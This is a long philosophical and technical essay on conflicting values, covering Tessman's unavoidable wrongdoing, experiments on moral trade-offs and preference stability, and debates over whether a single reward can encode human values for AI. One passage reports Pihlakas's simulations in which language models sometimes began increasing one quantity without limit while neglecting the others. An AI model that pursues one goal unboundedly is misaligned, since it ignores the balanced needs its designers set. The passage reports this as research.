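The philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that wrongdoing is sometimes unavoidable because "ought" doesn't always imply "can". In *Rocks and Hard Places*, she describes a doctor in a flooded hospital, a case based on real events during Hurricane Katrina. The staff have orders to get everyone out by the end of the day, but they can't move some of the patients. The doctor can give those patients a lethal dose of drugs, although many are in no condition to consent, or leave them to die slowly and alone. She is confident that the drugs are the better option. Tessman thinks the doctor still does something wrong, because she was required not to kill the patients and also required not to abandon them.

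On this account, losing a value does not always lead to a wrong. Tessman explains in *Moral Failure—Response to Critics* (2016) that some moral requirements are negotiable, meaning that something else can replace or compensate for what people lose when they break them. A stronger requirement that overrides a negotiable one cancels it. Non-negotiable requirements stay binding even when nobody can meet them. Breaking one imposes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit to anyone else makes up for.

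Tessman therefore rejects premise 2 for negotiable requirements but accepts a strong version of it for non-negotiable ones. A trivial promise would presumably be negotiable, so breaking it to prevent an accident wouldn't be a wrong. This makes the position more plausible, but it also means that Tessman, one of the main defenders of unavoidable wrongdoing, doesn't support the claim that *every* resolution of a conflict wrongs someone.

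Tessman's evidence for non-negotiable requirements is that people sometimes judge at once that they must do something and that they can't. Someone who loves a child doesn't work out whether protecting the child is possible before feeling that she has to. Tessman thinks we want others to respond to us this way, and that demanding a justification first would be a mistake. She admits this is risky. People's intuitions can reflect the ideology of their group, and some groups treat their own values as beyond question and other people as threats to them. If calculating about a value betrays it, we can't check the intuition in the usual ways. So the intuitions show that people experience impossible requirements, but are weaker evidence that the requirements are real.

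Sayre-McCord argues against dilemmas on moral grounds, starting from the reaction that calling Sophie a wrongdoer miscasts a victim, by holding her to standards that she couldn't possibly meet. A god who issued commandments that nobody could keep, and then condemned people for breaking them, would be treating them unfairly. Sayre-McCord thinks the same would be true of morality. The argument goes roughly like this:

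1. A moral theory that allows dilemmas demands the impossible.
2. Every such theory has a "fairer counterpart". This is the same theory, except that where the original requires both A and B and nobody could do both, the counterpart requires only A or B.
3. Any plausible theory recognises that demanding the impossible is unfair.
4. There is no other reason to prefer the original to its counterpart.
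5. So every plausible theory that allows dilemmas is worse, by its own standards, than one that doesn't.

One objection is that a fairer morality may not be the true one. If we studied a country's laws and thought of a fairer set, that wouldn't show that we had misread the existing laws. Sayre-McCord replies that morality differs from law because, to find out what its principles are, we have to ask which principles have a legitimate claim on us. Discovering a better set is therefore a reason to think that we had the wrong ones.

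Tessman can hardly use the objection about law, since she thinks morality is something people construct through what they value, not a set of independent facts. But she would reject step 4, because she thinks people who reasoned away every impossible requirement would also lose much of what they value and how they value it. A parent who felt no failure after being unable to save a child would lack something, and Tessman thinks a morality without impossible requirements would lack it too.

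The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sayre-McCord assumes that calling an act wrong means that the person deserves blame or guilt, and says that the argument is weaker if it means less than that. Tessman agrees that we can't blame Dr. Santana, who chose the better of two terrible options. They disagree about whether an act can be wrong when the person who did it isn't to blame. Tessman wants morality to assess actions as well as guide them, so that people who have done the best they could still recognise how awful it was. Ross and Sayre-McCord could recognise this too, by calling it a terrible loss that calls for regret and perhaps amends. If so, the word "wrong" makes little practical difference, though whether others use it may matter a great deal to someone in Dr. Santana's position.

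### Conflicts that disappear

Some conflicts go away when people think harder about what their values require or what their options are. In an early example from Plato, someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind and wants it back. Returning what one owes seems to conflict with protecting people from harm, but the conflict arises only if the weapon must be returned immediately. The borrower can respect both values by keeping the weapon until the friend has recovered and then returning it.

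Henry Richardson's idea of making ends more specific works in a similar way. If the surgeon who stopped judging her excellence by how many operations she performed can now operate well and still be a good mother, she serves both ends fully. The philosopher Alan Donagan went further and held that moral rules have no real exceptions, because each rule contains unstated conditions that account for the apparent exceptions.

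This method can make losses disappear too easily. Someone who always redefines honesty so that it permits whatever she wants to say has not resolved any conflicts. One check is to ask whether the old version of the value still matters. If the surgeon operates less often, some patients may wait longer, and calling her remaining work excellent doesn't help them. She has then resolved a conflict between two of her ends but not the conflict with her patients' needs. People can also specify only so much in advance. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* discusses the "uncodifiability thesis", which holds that nobody can fully spell out how moral properties depend on the other facts of a case. If the thesis is right, no list of specified rules will settle every conflict before it arises.

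*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives a mathematical model of a related method, which keeps the values fixed and divides the options more finely. In the model, a person scores each option on two values, and one option is better on the first value but worse on the second. She then divides one of the options into two ways of carrying it out that she had not considered before.

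For example, the critic may have thought of "telling the truth" without deciding how. Suppose there is a 3/4 chance that the critic would have given a verdict over dinner, and a 1/4 chance that the critic would have gone through the book in private and offered suggestions.

| Option | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| White lie | 3 | 7 |
| Truth, in some way or other | 8 | 2 |
| Truth over dinner | 7.5 | 0 |
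| Truth in private, with suggestions | 9.5 | 8 |

The old scores for the truth are weighted averages of the new ones. For kindness, 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 8 = 2, and for honesty, 3/4 × 7.5 + 1/4 × 9.5 = 8. But the critic can choose the private conversation instead of accepting the average, and that conversation beats the lie on both values. With a weight of *w* on honesty, the private conversation scores 8 + 1.5*w* and the lie scores 7 − 4*w*. The conversation wins for every *w* between 0 and 1, so the critic no longer needs to know how much honesty matters compared with kindness.

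The refinement could have helped less. If the private conversation had scored only 5 for kindness and the verdict over dinner 1, the averages would have been the same, but the lie would still have been kinder than either. The critic would have gained something even then, because the truth told in private would have beaten the lie at any *w* above about 0.24, whereas before the refinement the truth needed a *w* above 0.5.

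London and Mohseni's theorem gives conditions under which a person can hope for the better result. She doesn't know in advance what scores the finer options will get, so the model gives her a probability distribution over those scores. On each value, her present score for the option must equal its expected score after refinement, so that she isn't simply assuming good news. An option dominates if it is at least as good as every other option on both values and better on at least one. The theorem's main condition is that the outcomes she considers possible include a whole region, however small, in which one of the finer options dominates. When the conditions hold, the probability that refinement will reveal a dominating option is above zero.

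The proof is short. Any such region has a positive probability, and if the scores fall inside it, the dominating option has the highest weighted sum whatever the weights. The condition therefore does nearly all the work, since it comes close to saying that she thinks a way out is possible. The probability is also her own estimate, and it could be one in a million. London and Mohseni call the condition mild, because they think it fails only when someone is certain that no option could dominate. (It can also fail if she considers only a few exact sets of scores possible, since isolated points don't make up a region. But if one of those sets contains a dominating option, the conclusion still holds.)

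The theorem therefore gives a reason to look for better options but doesn't prove that they exist. It still casts doubt on the claim that every resolution violates some value. Someone who notices that honesty and kindness favour different answers can't conclude that she must fall short on one of them, because there may be an answer she hasn't thought of that satisfies both. A defender of the claim could reply that if such an answer was available all along, the values never really conflicted. This would make the claim true of all real conflicts, but only by excluding the ones that people manage to dissolve. It would also make real conflicts hard to recognise, since failing to find a better option doesn't show that there isn't one.

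Some conflicts almost certainly remain however finely the options are described. The guard has fixed Sophie's options, and no description of them will save both children. In other cases, people have to stop looking for a finer description because looking takes time. London and Mohseni also prove that if each refinement has the same cost, and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, a person should go on refining as long as the next step's expected gain is at least its cost. The critic loses very little by thinking about the novel for another day. Dr. Santana had only until the end of the day, and thinking for longer would have meant abandoning the patients she was thinking about.

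## What people's choices show

The doctor in the flooded hospital faced her conflict once, but researchers can present people with an imaginary conflict dozens of times, using different numbers, and check whether one ranking fits all their answers.

### Trading civilians for soldiers

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner, which would save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers would die without bombing, and killing 4 million civilians would save them all. Participants could also choose options in between, which would save about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

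Each participant answered 21 versions of the question, with different numbers, under each of two descriptions of the war. In the basic description, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Seventy-one percent of the participants chose at least once to sacrifice some of the civilians but not all. This counts against a suggestion by the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene that harming bystanders sets off an emotional alarm, which acts as a prohibition that people can't weigh against anything else. These participants weren't simply maximising the number of survivors either. Every civilian death saved more than one soldier, so maximising survivors would have meant sacrificing all the civilians every time.

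The researchers used an economic test called the generalized axiom of revealed preference to check whether a single ranking fitted each person's answers. Two of the versions illustrate the test. Each pair gives the number of civilians spared and the number of soldiers saved, in millions.

| Version | Options |
|---|---|
| First | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) |
| Second | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |

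Suppose someone chooses (0, 6) in the first version and (1, 3) in the second.

1. In the first version she passed over (1, 4), which is better than (1, 3) because it saves a million more soldiers. So she ranks (0, 6) above (1, 3).
2. In the second version she passed over (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6) for the same reason. So she ranks (1, 3) above (0, 6).

These two rankings contradict each other. Contradictions can also run through a chain of several versions, and a person could produce up to 152 contradictions across all 21. If she produces none, some utility function fits all her answers. This result would be trivial if the function could depend on anything, but it can depend only on how many people live, and it must increase with the number of survivors of either kind.

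Under the basic description, 71% of participants never contradicted themselves, compared with 77% and 78% under the other two. Random answers typically produced 61 contradictions. The researchers also built simulated participants by taking each of the 21 answers from a different real person, so that the simulated participants responded to the numbers as people do on average. These typically produced 45 contradictions.

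Anyone who gives the same extreme answer in all 21 versions, such as sparing every civilian, will always be consistent, and 367 participants did this. The answers of participants who compromised are therefore more informative. Under the basic description, 59% of these participants had no contradictions and 92% had seven or fewer.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has a system that weighs moral values and picks the option with the highest "rightness". They argue that no inflexible rule could produce such consistent compromises, and that nobody could produce them by conscious reasoning, which would mean keeping track of up to 435 comparisons. But someone could produce them by following the inflexible rule of always going exactly halfway between the two extremes, where the options allow it. She would choose as if she were maximising the number of civilians spared multiplied by the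 number of soldiers saved, and so would pass the test without weighing anything. The average participant did not follow this rule, since people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Still, the rule shows that consistent answers are weak evidence about how people arrive at them. Greene replied that his theory is compatible with people compromising. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that it still can't explain compromises that respect the axioms of rational choice, but the halfway rule makes that answer less decisive.

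The researchers also fitted a function to the participants' average answers. With *c* for civilians spared and *s* for soldiers saved, it was close to

√(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*)

This is the square-root rule used for pleasure and meaning, with a weight added. The weight on civilians, *α*, was 0.61 under the basic description, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. In the version with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers, the function is highest when about 2.0, 2.9 and 1.6 million civilians are spared, respectively.

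No single function of the numbers of survivors fits all three descriptions. Among the 78% of participants who changed their answers between descriptions, about half did not contradict themselves under either. Guzmán and colleagues infer that people build a temporary function for each situation. But a permanent function that also took account of who had chosen to take part in the war would give the same answers, so the experiment can't show which kind people use.

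The results are good evidence that a utility function can represent people's choices, at least choices of this kind. They don't support monism, because the fitted function has a separate term for each group, as a pluralist's function would. A common measure is also more plausible when both sides of the trade are human lives.

### Refusing to name a price

People often refuse to compare at all when one side of the trade is money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important and so forbids its members to compare it with ordinary values. Exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one is a taboo trade-off. In the paper's first experiment, political activists with a wide range of views judged routine trades, such as paying for a house or a gardener, and taboo ones, such as paying for a baby or a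 body organ. A second experiment did not seek out people with extreme politics.

The taboo trades provoked moral outrage, which the researchers define as a mixture of harsh judgements of character, anger, and support for punishing the offender. They also led to "moral cleansing", in which people act to reaffirm the threatened value. Tetlock and colleagues' explanation, "To compare is to destroy", resembles Raz's account of why people won't leave a spouse for a month in return for money. Their theory implies that merely considering an indecent offer is a fault, and considering it for longer is worse, even if the person finally turns it down.

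Outrage doesn't rule out a utility function. A mother who would never sell her child still ranks keeping the child above every sum offered, and a utility function can represent that ranking for any finite list of offers. Outrage is better evidence that people reject a common measure, though their choices may still reveal one. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people say a sacred value has infinite weight, but their choices may contradict this. For example, someone who says life has infinite value may still take a small risk of death by crossing the street for a ten-dollar bill.

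Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For example, a hospital that refuses an expensive operation seems to be putting a price on a patient's life, but it can say that the money will save other patients. Accepting the trade-off is hard to reconcile with giving lives infinite weight. A fixed exchange rate between lives and dollars doesn't fit easily either, since the new description may leave the lives and the dollars unchanged. This sensitivity to wording also makes the rate difficult to measure, because someone asked "How much money is this friendship worth?" may be reacting to the question itself.

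### Cycles, or changes of mind

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky set out to produce cyclic preferences. He started from a rule many people would find sensible, in which an employer chooses the applicant with the higher intelligence score unless the scores are within three points of each other, in which case the employer chooses the more experienced applicant. Like ignoring small risks, this rule can lead to a cycle because several small differences can add up to a large one.

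Tversky used five gambles. The first, *a*, paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before, but its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, so the last, *e*, paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. He displayed the probabilities as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. After trying 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session, he kept the eight who seemed most likely to produce cycles. They then chose between every pair 20 times over five weeks.

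The first of these students chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80%, and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time. Six of the eight students made majority choices that formed cycles like this, and Tversky judged five of the six statistically significant. Another student explained that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. When Tversky asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

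Cycles can also arise when someone compares two options one value at a time and then adds up the advantages on each side. Tversky proved that when three or more values matter, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if every advantage counts in proportion to its size. Some of the students in May's experiment seem to have broken this condition in an extreme way, by counting all advantages equally, whatever their size.

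Tversky's percentages combine choices from different weeks, which can make transitive preferences look intransitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a professor who always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks three places A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Her preferences are transitive every day, but over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters.

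Such a person can't produce just any percentages, however. If she prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, she must have both preferences at least 80% of the time, and on those occasions she also prefers A to C. In general, if P(A, B) is how often she chooses A over B,

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

The professor just meets this condition, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Tversky's first student broke it for the gambles *a*, *d* and *e*, where the sum is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily explain the excess, and a test of all the student's choices together gives a p-value of 0.34, far from significant. Six of the eight students broke the condition at least once, but only one did so to a statistically significant degree.

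Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students not selected for cyclic choices. They updated the prizes and added two more sets of gambles, which gave 54 sets of choices. Two of these broke the condition significantly, both from the same student. With 54 tests at the usual 5% level, we would expect up to two or three false alarms. The test was strong enough to detect most violations, catching 77% of them in simulated data. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites this work for the view that violations of transitivity are relatively scarce, and adds that they may appear when a test mixes different motivations.

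This removes much of the evidence for cycles, but it doesn't show that each student had one utility function. The analysis allows a person to have a different ranking on every occasion, chosen from the 120 possible rankings of five gambles. One function would fit the professor's choices if it took her location into account, but nobody knows what fact, if any, would do the same for the students.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a student's preferences were transitive either. The student who described his rule to Tversky passed, although that rule produces cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a model with changing cyclic preferences might fit the same data, but prefer their own because it is simpler.

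### The same patients on another day

People also change their answers to moral questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in such things as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Six pairs appeared in every session, mixed in varying order with dozens of others. The larger of their two studies used answers from 52 people, who had up to ten sessions over two weeks.

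When almost everyone agreed about a pair, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. For three pairs that divided the participants, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers varied. Careless people would presumably answer quickly, but on the divisive pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used these weights to score the patients. Answers to the divisive pairs were less stable when the two patients' scores were close.

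Someone with a single utility function and some random error would waver like this. In the model the researchers used, the probability of choosing the patient with the higher score is 1/(1 + e^−*g*), where *g* is the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99%. But someone who has no ranking between two patients would also waver if she had to choose one, so wavering doesn't show which kind of person she is.

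*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session to see whether the weights had changed. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Among the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures, the weights shifted considerably from one session to the next.

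Many of the steadier participants relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what they thought, and the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues point out that the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to act on the participants' views. We should trust the earlier answers if the participants were tired, and the later ones if they had thought it through.

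Interviews can help distinguish a change of mind from random error. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their opinion on whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked for their reasons. This is more like the surgeon's rethinking of what excellence meant than like random error. A function fitted to all of a participant's answers would average their new view with the one they had given up.

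### Conflict and indifference

The kidney studies required people to choose a patient even when they couldn't decide. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models what such forced answers may hide. In the model, a person has several "priorities", each with its own weight and a complete and transitive ranking of whole policies, such as rules for allocating kidneys. The person's view of a single case follows from these rankings. Suppose a woman must choose whether a runaway trolley hits her mother or a thousand strangers. One of her priorities is to save as many people as possible, and another is to protect her family.

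Flanigan and Si total the case for each side separately and keep both totals, whereas a weighted sum keeps only the difference between them. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as she might be if a trolley could hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both are large and nearly equal, she is conflicted. She has a preference only if enough is at stake and one total is clearly larger.

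The friend with the bad novel illustrates this. Honesty and kindness are each scored from 0 to 1 and have equal weight. The truth's advantage on honesty is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25, and the lie's advantage on kindness is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.25. In this example, the critic is indifferent if the two advantages add up to less than 0.04, and otherwise in conflict if they differ by less than a fifth of their sum. For comparison, the critic also has to choose between blue and black ink for a note to the friend.

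| Choice | Case for the first | Case for the second | Sum | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth or lie | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | Conflict |
| Truth or slightly kinder lie | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.525 | 0.025 | Conflict |
| Blue or black ink | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | Indifference |
| Blue or black ink, if the friend likes black | 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.025 | Black |

An improvement of 0.025 is enough to settle the choice of ink but not the choice between truth and lie, just as the raise wasn't enough to settle the choice between law and music. A weighted sum would treat both the ink choice and the choice between truth and lie as ties that any improvement breaks.

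Flanigan and Si prove that the usual model, in which each option has one score and people compare scores with some random error, is a special case of theirs. In this special case, both thresholds are zero, so conflict and indifference never occur, and each priority must apply to every case separately, which priorities about fairness often can't. Suppose there are two equally good prizes, and someone wants neither Ann nor Bob to go without. If we ask her only who should get the first prize, this priority favours Ann if Bob will get the second, and Bob if Ann will. We haven't told her who will get the second prize, so the two considerations cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that a priority perfectly balanced in this way has no effect on the answers to such questions, however many we ask. A utility function could therefore fit every answer and still leave out something the person cares about.

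Forced answers cause a different problem when someone's values conflict, because she may pick at random or always follow her favourite value. Flanigan and Si simulated people who did this, and a program that chose questions to learn how much weight they gave each value. When the simulated people settled their conflicts in ways that didn't match the program's assumptions, its estimates were much less accurate by some measures and slightly less accurate by others. When they could report conflict or indifference instead, the program needed considerably fewer questions. Even a single "can't decide" answer covering both helped.

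The example of the novel suggests why. A forced answer of "the truth" shows only that *w* is at least 0.5, but with the thresholds above, a report of conflict shows that *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The researchers designed the simulated people to have conflicts, so the simulations show what we would gain if real people have them too. We can't learn whether they do from the kidney studies or Tversky's experiments, because none of them let people say that they couldn't decide.

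## The dispute over giving AI human values as one number

Companies that train language models also learn about people's values from forced choices. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers from a model. The developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these picks by giving each answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. When honesty favours one answer and kindness the other, one answer must score higher or the two must tie. People who work on AI have argued since at least 2007 about whether one number can represent human values.

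### A function with many terms

In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky complained about people who thought they had found a simple utility function that would make a superintelligent machine safe. One of them might propose that the machine maximise complexity. If someone objects that this leaves out a mother's love for her children, the proposer replies that family relationships are complex, so the machine will encourage them. Yudkowsky answers that the machine would look for something more complex than families. The reply also shows that the proposer values parental love for itself, because they defend complexity by saying it leads to that love. If complexity were their ultimate value, they would have to say that love is good only because it makes the world more complex.

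Yudkowsky argued that humans have many values that aren't derived from one another, and that leaving out even one could be disastrous. For example, a machine might give people everything they want except control over their own lives. He still thought in terms of a utility function, because such a function "can contain an arbitrary number of terms". He therefore rejected monism, the view that all values reduce to one, but held that a single utility function could represent many values if it had enough terms.

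The essay doesn't discuss how to weigh the terms, or whether people rank every pair of options. One commenter also objected that an agent that maximises a fixed function will never knowingly change it, so nothing the agent learns can alter what it treats as important.

### Whether one reward is enough

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called the reward, after each step and learns to maximise the total. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed what he called the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected total reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and suggested that maximising reward could explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They saw no special difficulty in conflicting goals, since one reward can represent a weighted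 combination of them.

Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that agents need a list of rewards, one for each objective. Silver and colleagues had set such methods aside as solutions to special cases. One practical advantage of a list is that nobody has to fix the weights before training, as a weighted sum requires. An agent that has learned separately how honest and how kind each action is can change the weight on honesty later.

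In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. A Markov reward, the usual kind, depends only on the agent's latest situation and action. Suppose a machine hands out two equal prizes, one after the other, and fairness requires that Ann and Bob get one each, in either order. Let *a* be the reward for giving the second prize to Ann, and *b* the reward for giving it to Bob. If Ann got the first prize, Bob should get the second, so *b* must be greater than *a*. If Bob got the first, *a* must be greater than *b*, and no pair of numbers meets both requirements.

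The problem in this example comes from not taking the first prize into account, and a single reward that did so would solve it. Keeping a running total for each person would also work, if the machine tried to make the smaller total as large as possible.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They consider preferences over histories, meaning sequences of what an agent observes and does, and over lotteries between histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions (completeness, transitivity, Independence and Continuity) and a fifth condition about time. The utility of a history then has the form

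u(*t*, then *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*)

Here *t* is a single step, *h* is whatever follows it, r(*t*) is the reward for the step, and γ(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts after that step. A step can therefore add to the value of what follows and shrink the differences between possible futures, but it can't reverse which one is better. Giving Ann the first prize reverses our preference about the second, so the fair machine's goal breaks the fifth condition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about promises. Making a promise changes which later action is better, and a Markov reward can't easily represent this unless the description of each later situation includes the promise.

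The fifth condition matters less for value conflict than the four older ones. Preferences that satisfy those four can always be represented by a single reward, although it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Critics who argue that human values don't fit into one number therefore have to show that those values break one of the four older conditions.

### Gaps and safety limits

Completeness, the requirement that a person either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, is the obvious condition that human values might fail. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, and for the latter they mention justice and mercy, an example Berlin also uses. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode a goal only if the values involved are both comparable and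 commensurable. This is right about comparability but too strong about commensurability, since a person can rank her options without a common measure, and a reward can represent that ranking if the ranking meets the other conditions.

A value can also break Independence if it works as a limit. Bowling and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its designers tell it to go as fast as possible, provided that its average safety score is at least 0, and it has three plans:

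| Plan | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 |
| Reckless | 3 | −1 |
| Crawling | 0 | 2 |

The careful plan is preferred to the reckless one, which fails the safety test. Suppose the taxi instead tosses a coin, following the chosen plan on heads and crawling on tails. With the coin toss, the careful plan has an average speed of 0.5 and an average safety of 1, while the reckless plan has an average speed of 1.5 and an average safety of 0.5. Both now pass the test, and the reckless plan is preferred because it is faster. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no expected total of rewards can represent the designers' instruction.

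Bowling and colleagues infer that such instructions are not goals in their sense, but one could just as well infer that rewards are too limited. Being unable to express this instruction matters little, however, because it poorly reflects how people value safety. It lets the taxi drive recklessly half the time as long as it crawls the other half.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies similar reasoning to animals. Having several needs doesn't defeat the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function like Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines them into one number. If the weight on a need depends on circumstances, the description of the situation can include those circumstances. The difficulty, according to the paper, is that a need may be a minimum the animal must meet rather than a quantity to maximise.

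The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas has proposed building machines with several goals modeled on such needs. Each goal would have a target, so a machine would have no reason to pursue a goal past its target and would do best by working on whichever goal was furthest behind. Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models on simple simulations that required keeping several quantities near their targets over many steps. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they later began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the rest, and they seldom recovered. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

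Keramati and Gutkin's function would give a machine the same reasons to stop and to keep its goals in balance as the proposal would, though the proposal is sometimes taken as an alternative to utility functions. Pihlakas opposes a function that always rewards more of something. That is a sensible worry about the function's shape, and it would apply equally to a list of rewards if none had an upper limit.

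By 2026 the dispute had largely moved from what a reward can represent to what researchers should use in its place. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as one language among several for expressing goals. They argue that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences that the whole reward function expresses. They list lexicographic goals among those that can express more than a Markov reward can, but dynamic programming, an efficient way of working out the best plan step by step, no longer works for them. Abel and Ho leave open which conditions goals should satisfy.

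Engineers have begun to keep objectives separate in practice. *LEMUR* (2026) objects that training on human comparisons usually combines several criteria into one score. Its method learns a separate reward model for each objective. It also learns a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) that suit different trade-offs between the objectives, but someone still has to choose which policy to use.

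### Arguments from plural values

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued in 2018 that machines making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense. He relied on theorems about comparing populations. If we rank populations by their total happiness, any population of people with excellent lives ranks below some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Most people find this hard to accept, but the theorems show that no ranking can avoid it while meeting a few other conditions that seem just as hard to give up. Eckersley proposed that a machine should instead be uncertain about its objective, with either a ranking that doesn't order every pair of outcomes or several complete rankings with a probability for each.

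The theorems show that every utility function of this kind will conflict with some strong moral intuition, but not that such a function is impossible. A person who decides which intuition to abandon can have a complete ranking. Eckersley's proposal suits someone who hasn't decided. It also has to be implemented carefully, because a machine that simply averaged the utilities from its various rankings would be maximising a single function again.

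Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to utility functions because these assume that people can always commensurate their values, that is, combine them into one verdict. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. For the friend with the novel, one procedure would assess how honest each answer is and another how kind. A third would try to combine these assessments based on the circumstances. It might weight the two values, put one first, or require a minimum of one and maximise the other, and it might leave some answers unranked. Finally, the model would choose an answer.

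They conclude that learning a reward function from people's choices suits narrow tasks, where people are willing to put their values on a single scale. They think a general assistant should follow standards for what a good assistant does, which the people affected would have to negotiate, rather than try to satisfy its user's preferences. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies that such standards can also conflict. A good assistant is presumably both honest and considerate, so it would have the same difficulty with the novel.

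### Asking a person

Chang thinks that machines should recognise when options are on a par and ask a human. *Human in the Loop!* argues that a machine may toss a coin when it is uncertain, when options are incomparable, or when a word is vague, but never just because two options are on a par. According to *The Parity Model*, an account by Oxford's Faculty of Law, Chang has led a one-year project to build simplified versions of such a system. One intended use is hiring, where the program notifies the hiring committee when it finds two candidates on a par, and the committee decides which values matter most for the job. Its answer settles the case and changes how the program ranks later candidates. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she still expected misalignment if AI development continues on its present course.

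The machine first has to detect that a choice is hard, and Wang argues that the usual methods can't. A weighted sum ranks every pair of options or rates them equal. The main alternative is to compute the Pareto frontier, which contains every option that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another. But the frontier is far too broad to identify hard choices. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake. Both options are on the frontier because the cake tastes better, yet the choice isn't hard. The frontier can also contain exactly equal options alongside unranked ones.

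Wang suggests giving a machine several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all score the same option highest, the machine prefers it, and if they disagree, the choice is hard. This turns the set of utility functions that represented an incomplete ranking into a design for a machine. With one model at *w* = 0.4 and another at 0.6, the machine would report that it can't rank the painful truth about the novel against the lie. If the critic then committed to honesty, the machine could drop the lower weight, which is roughly the kind of adjustment Chang has in mind.

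Wang hasn't tested the idea, and somebody would still have to choose the range of weights. People's forced choices reveal little about that range, and Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell an unranked pair from a tie or from their own uncertainty. Flanigan and Si's simulations offer some hope, since even a single "can't decide" answer helped their program learn the weights.

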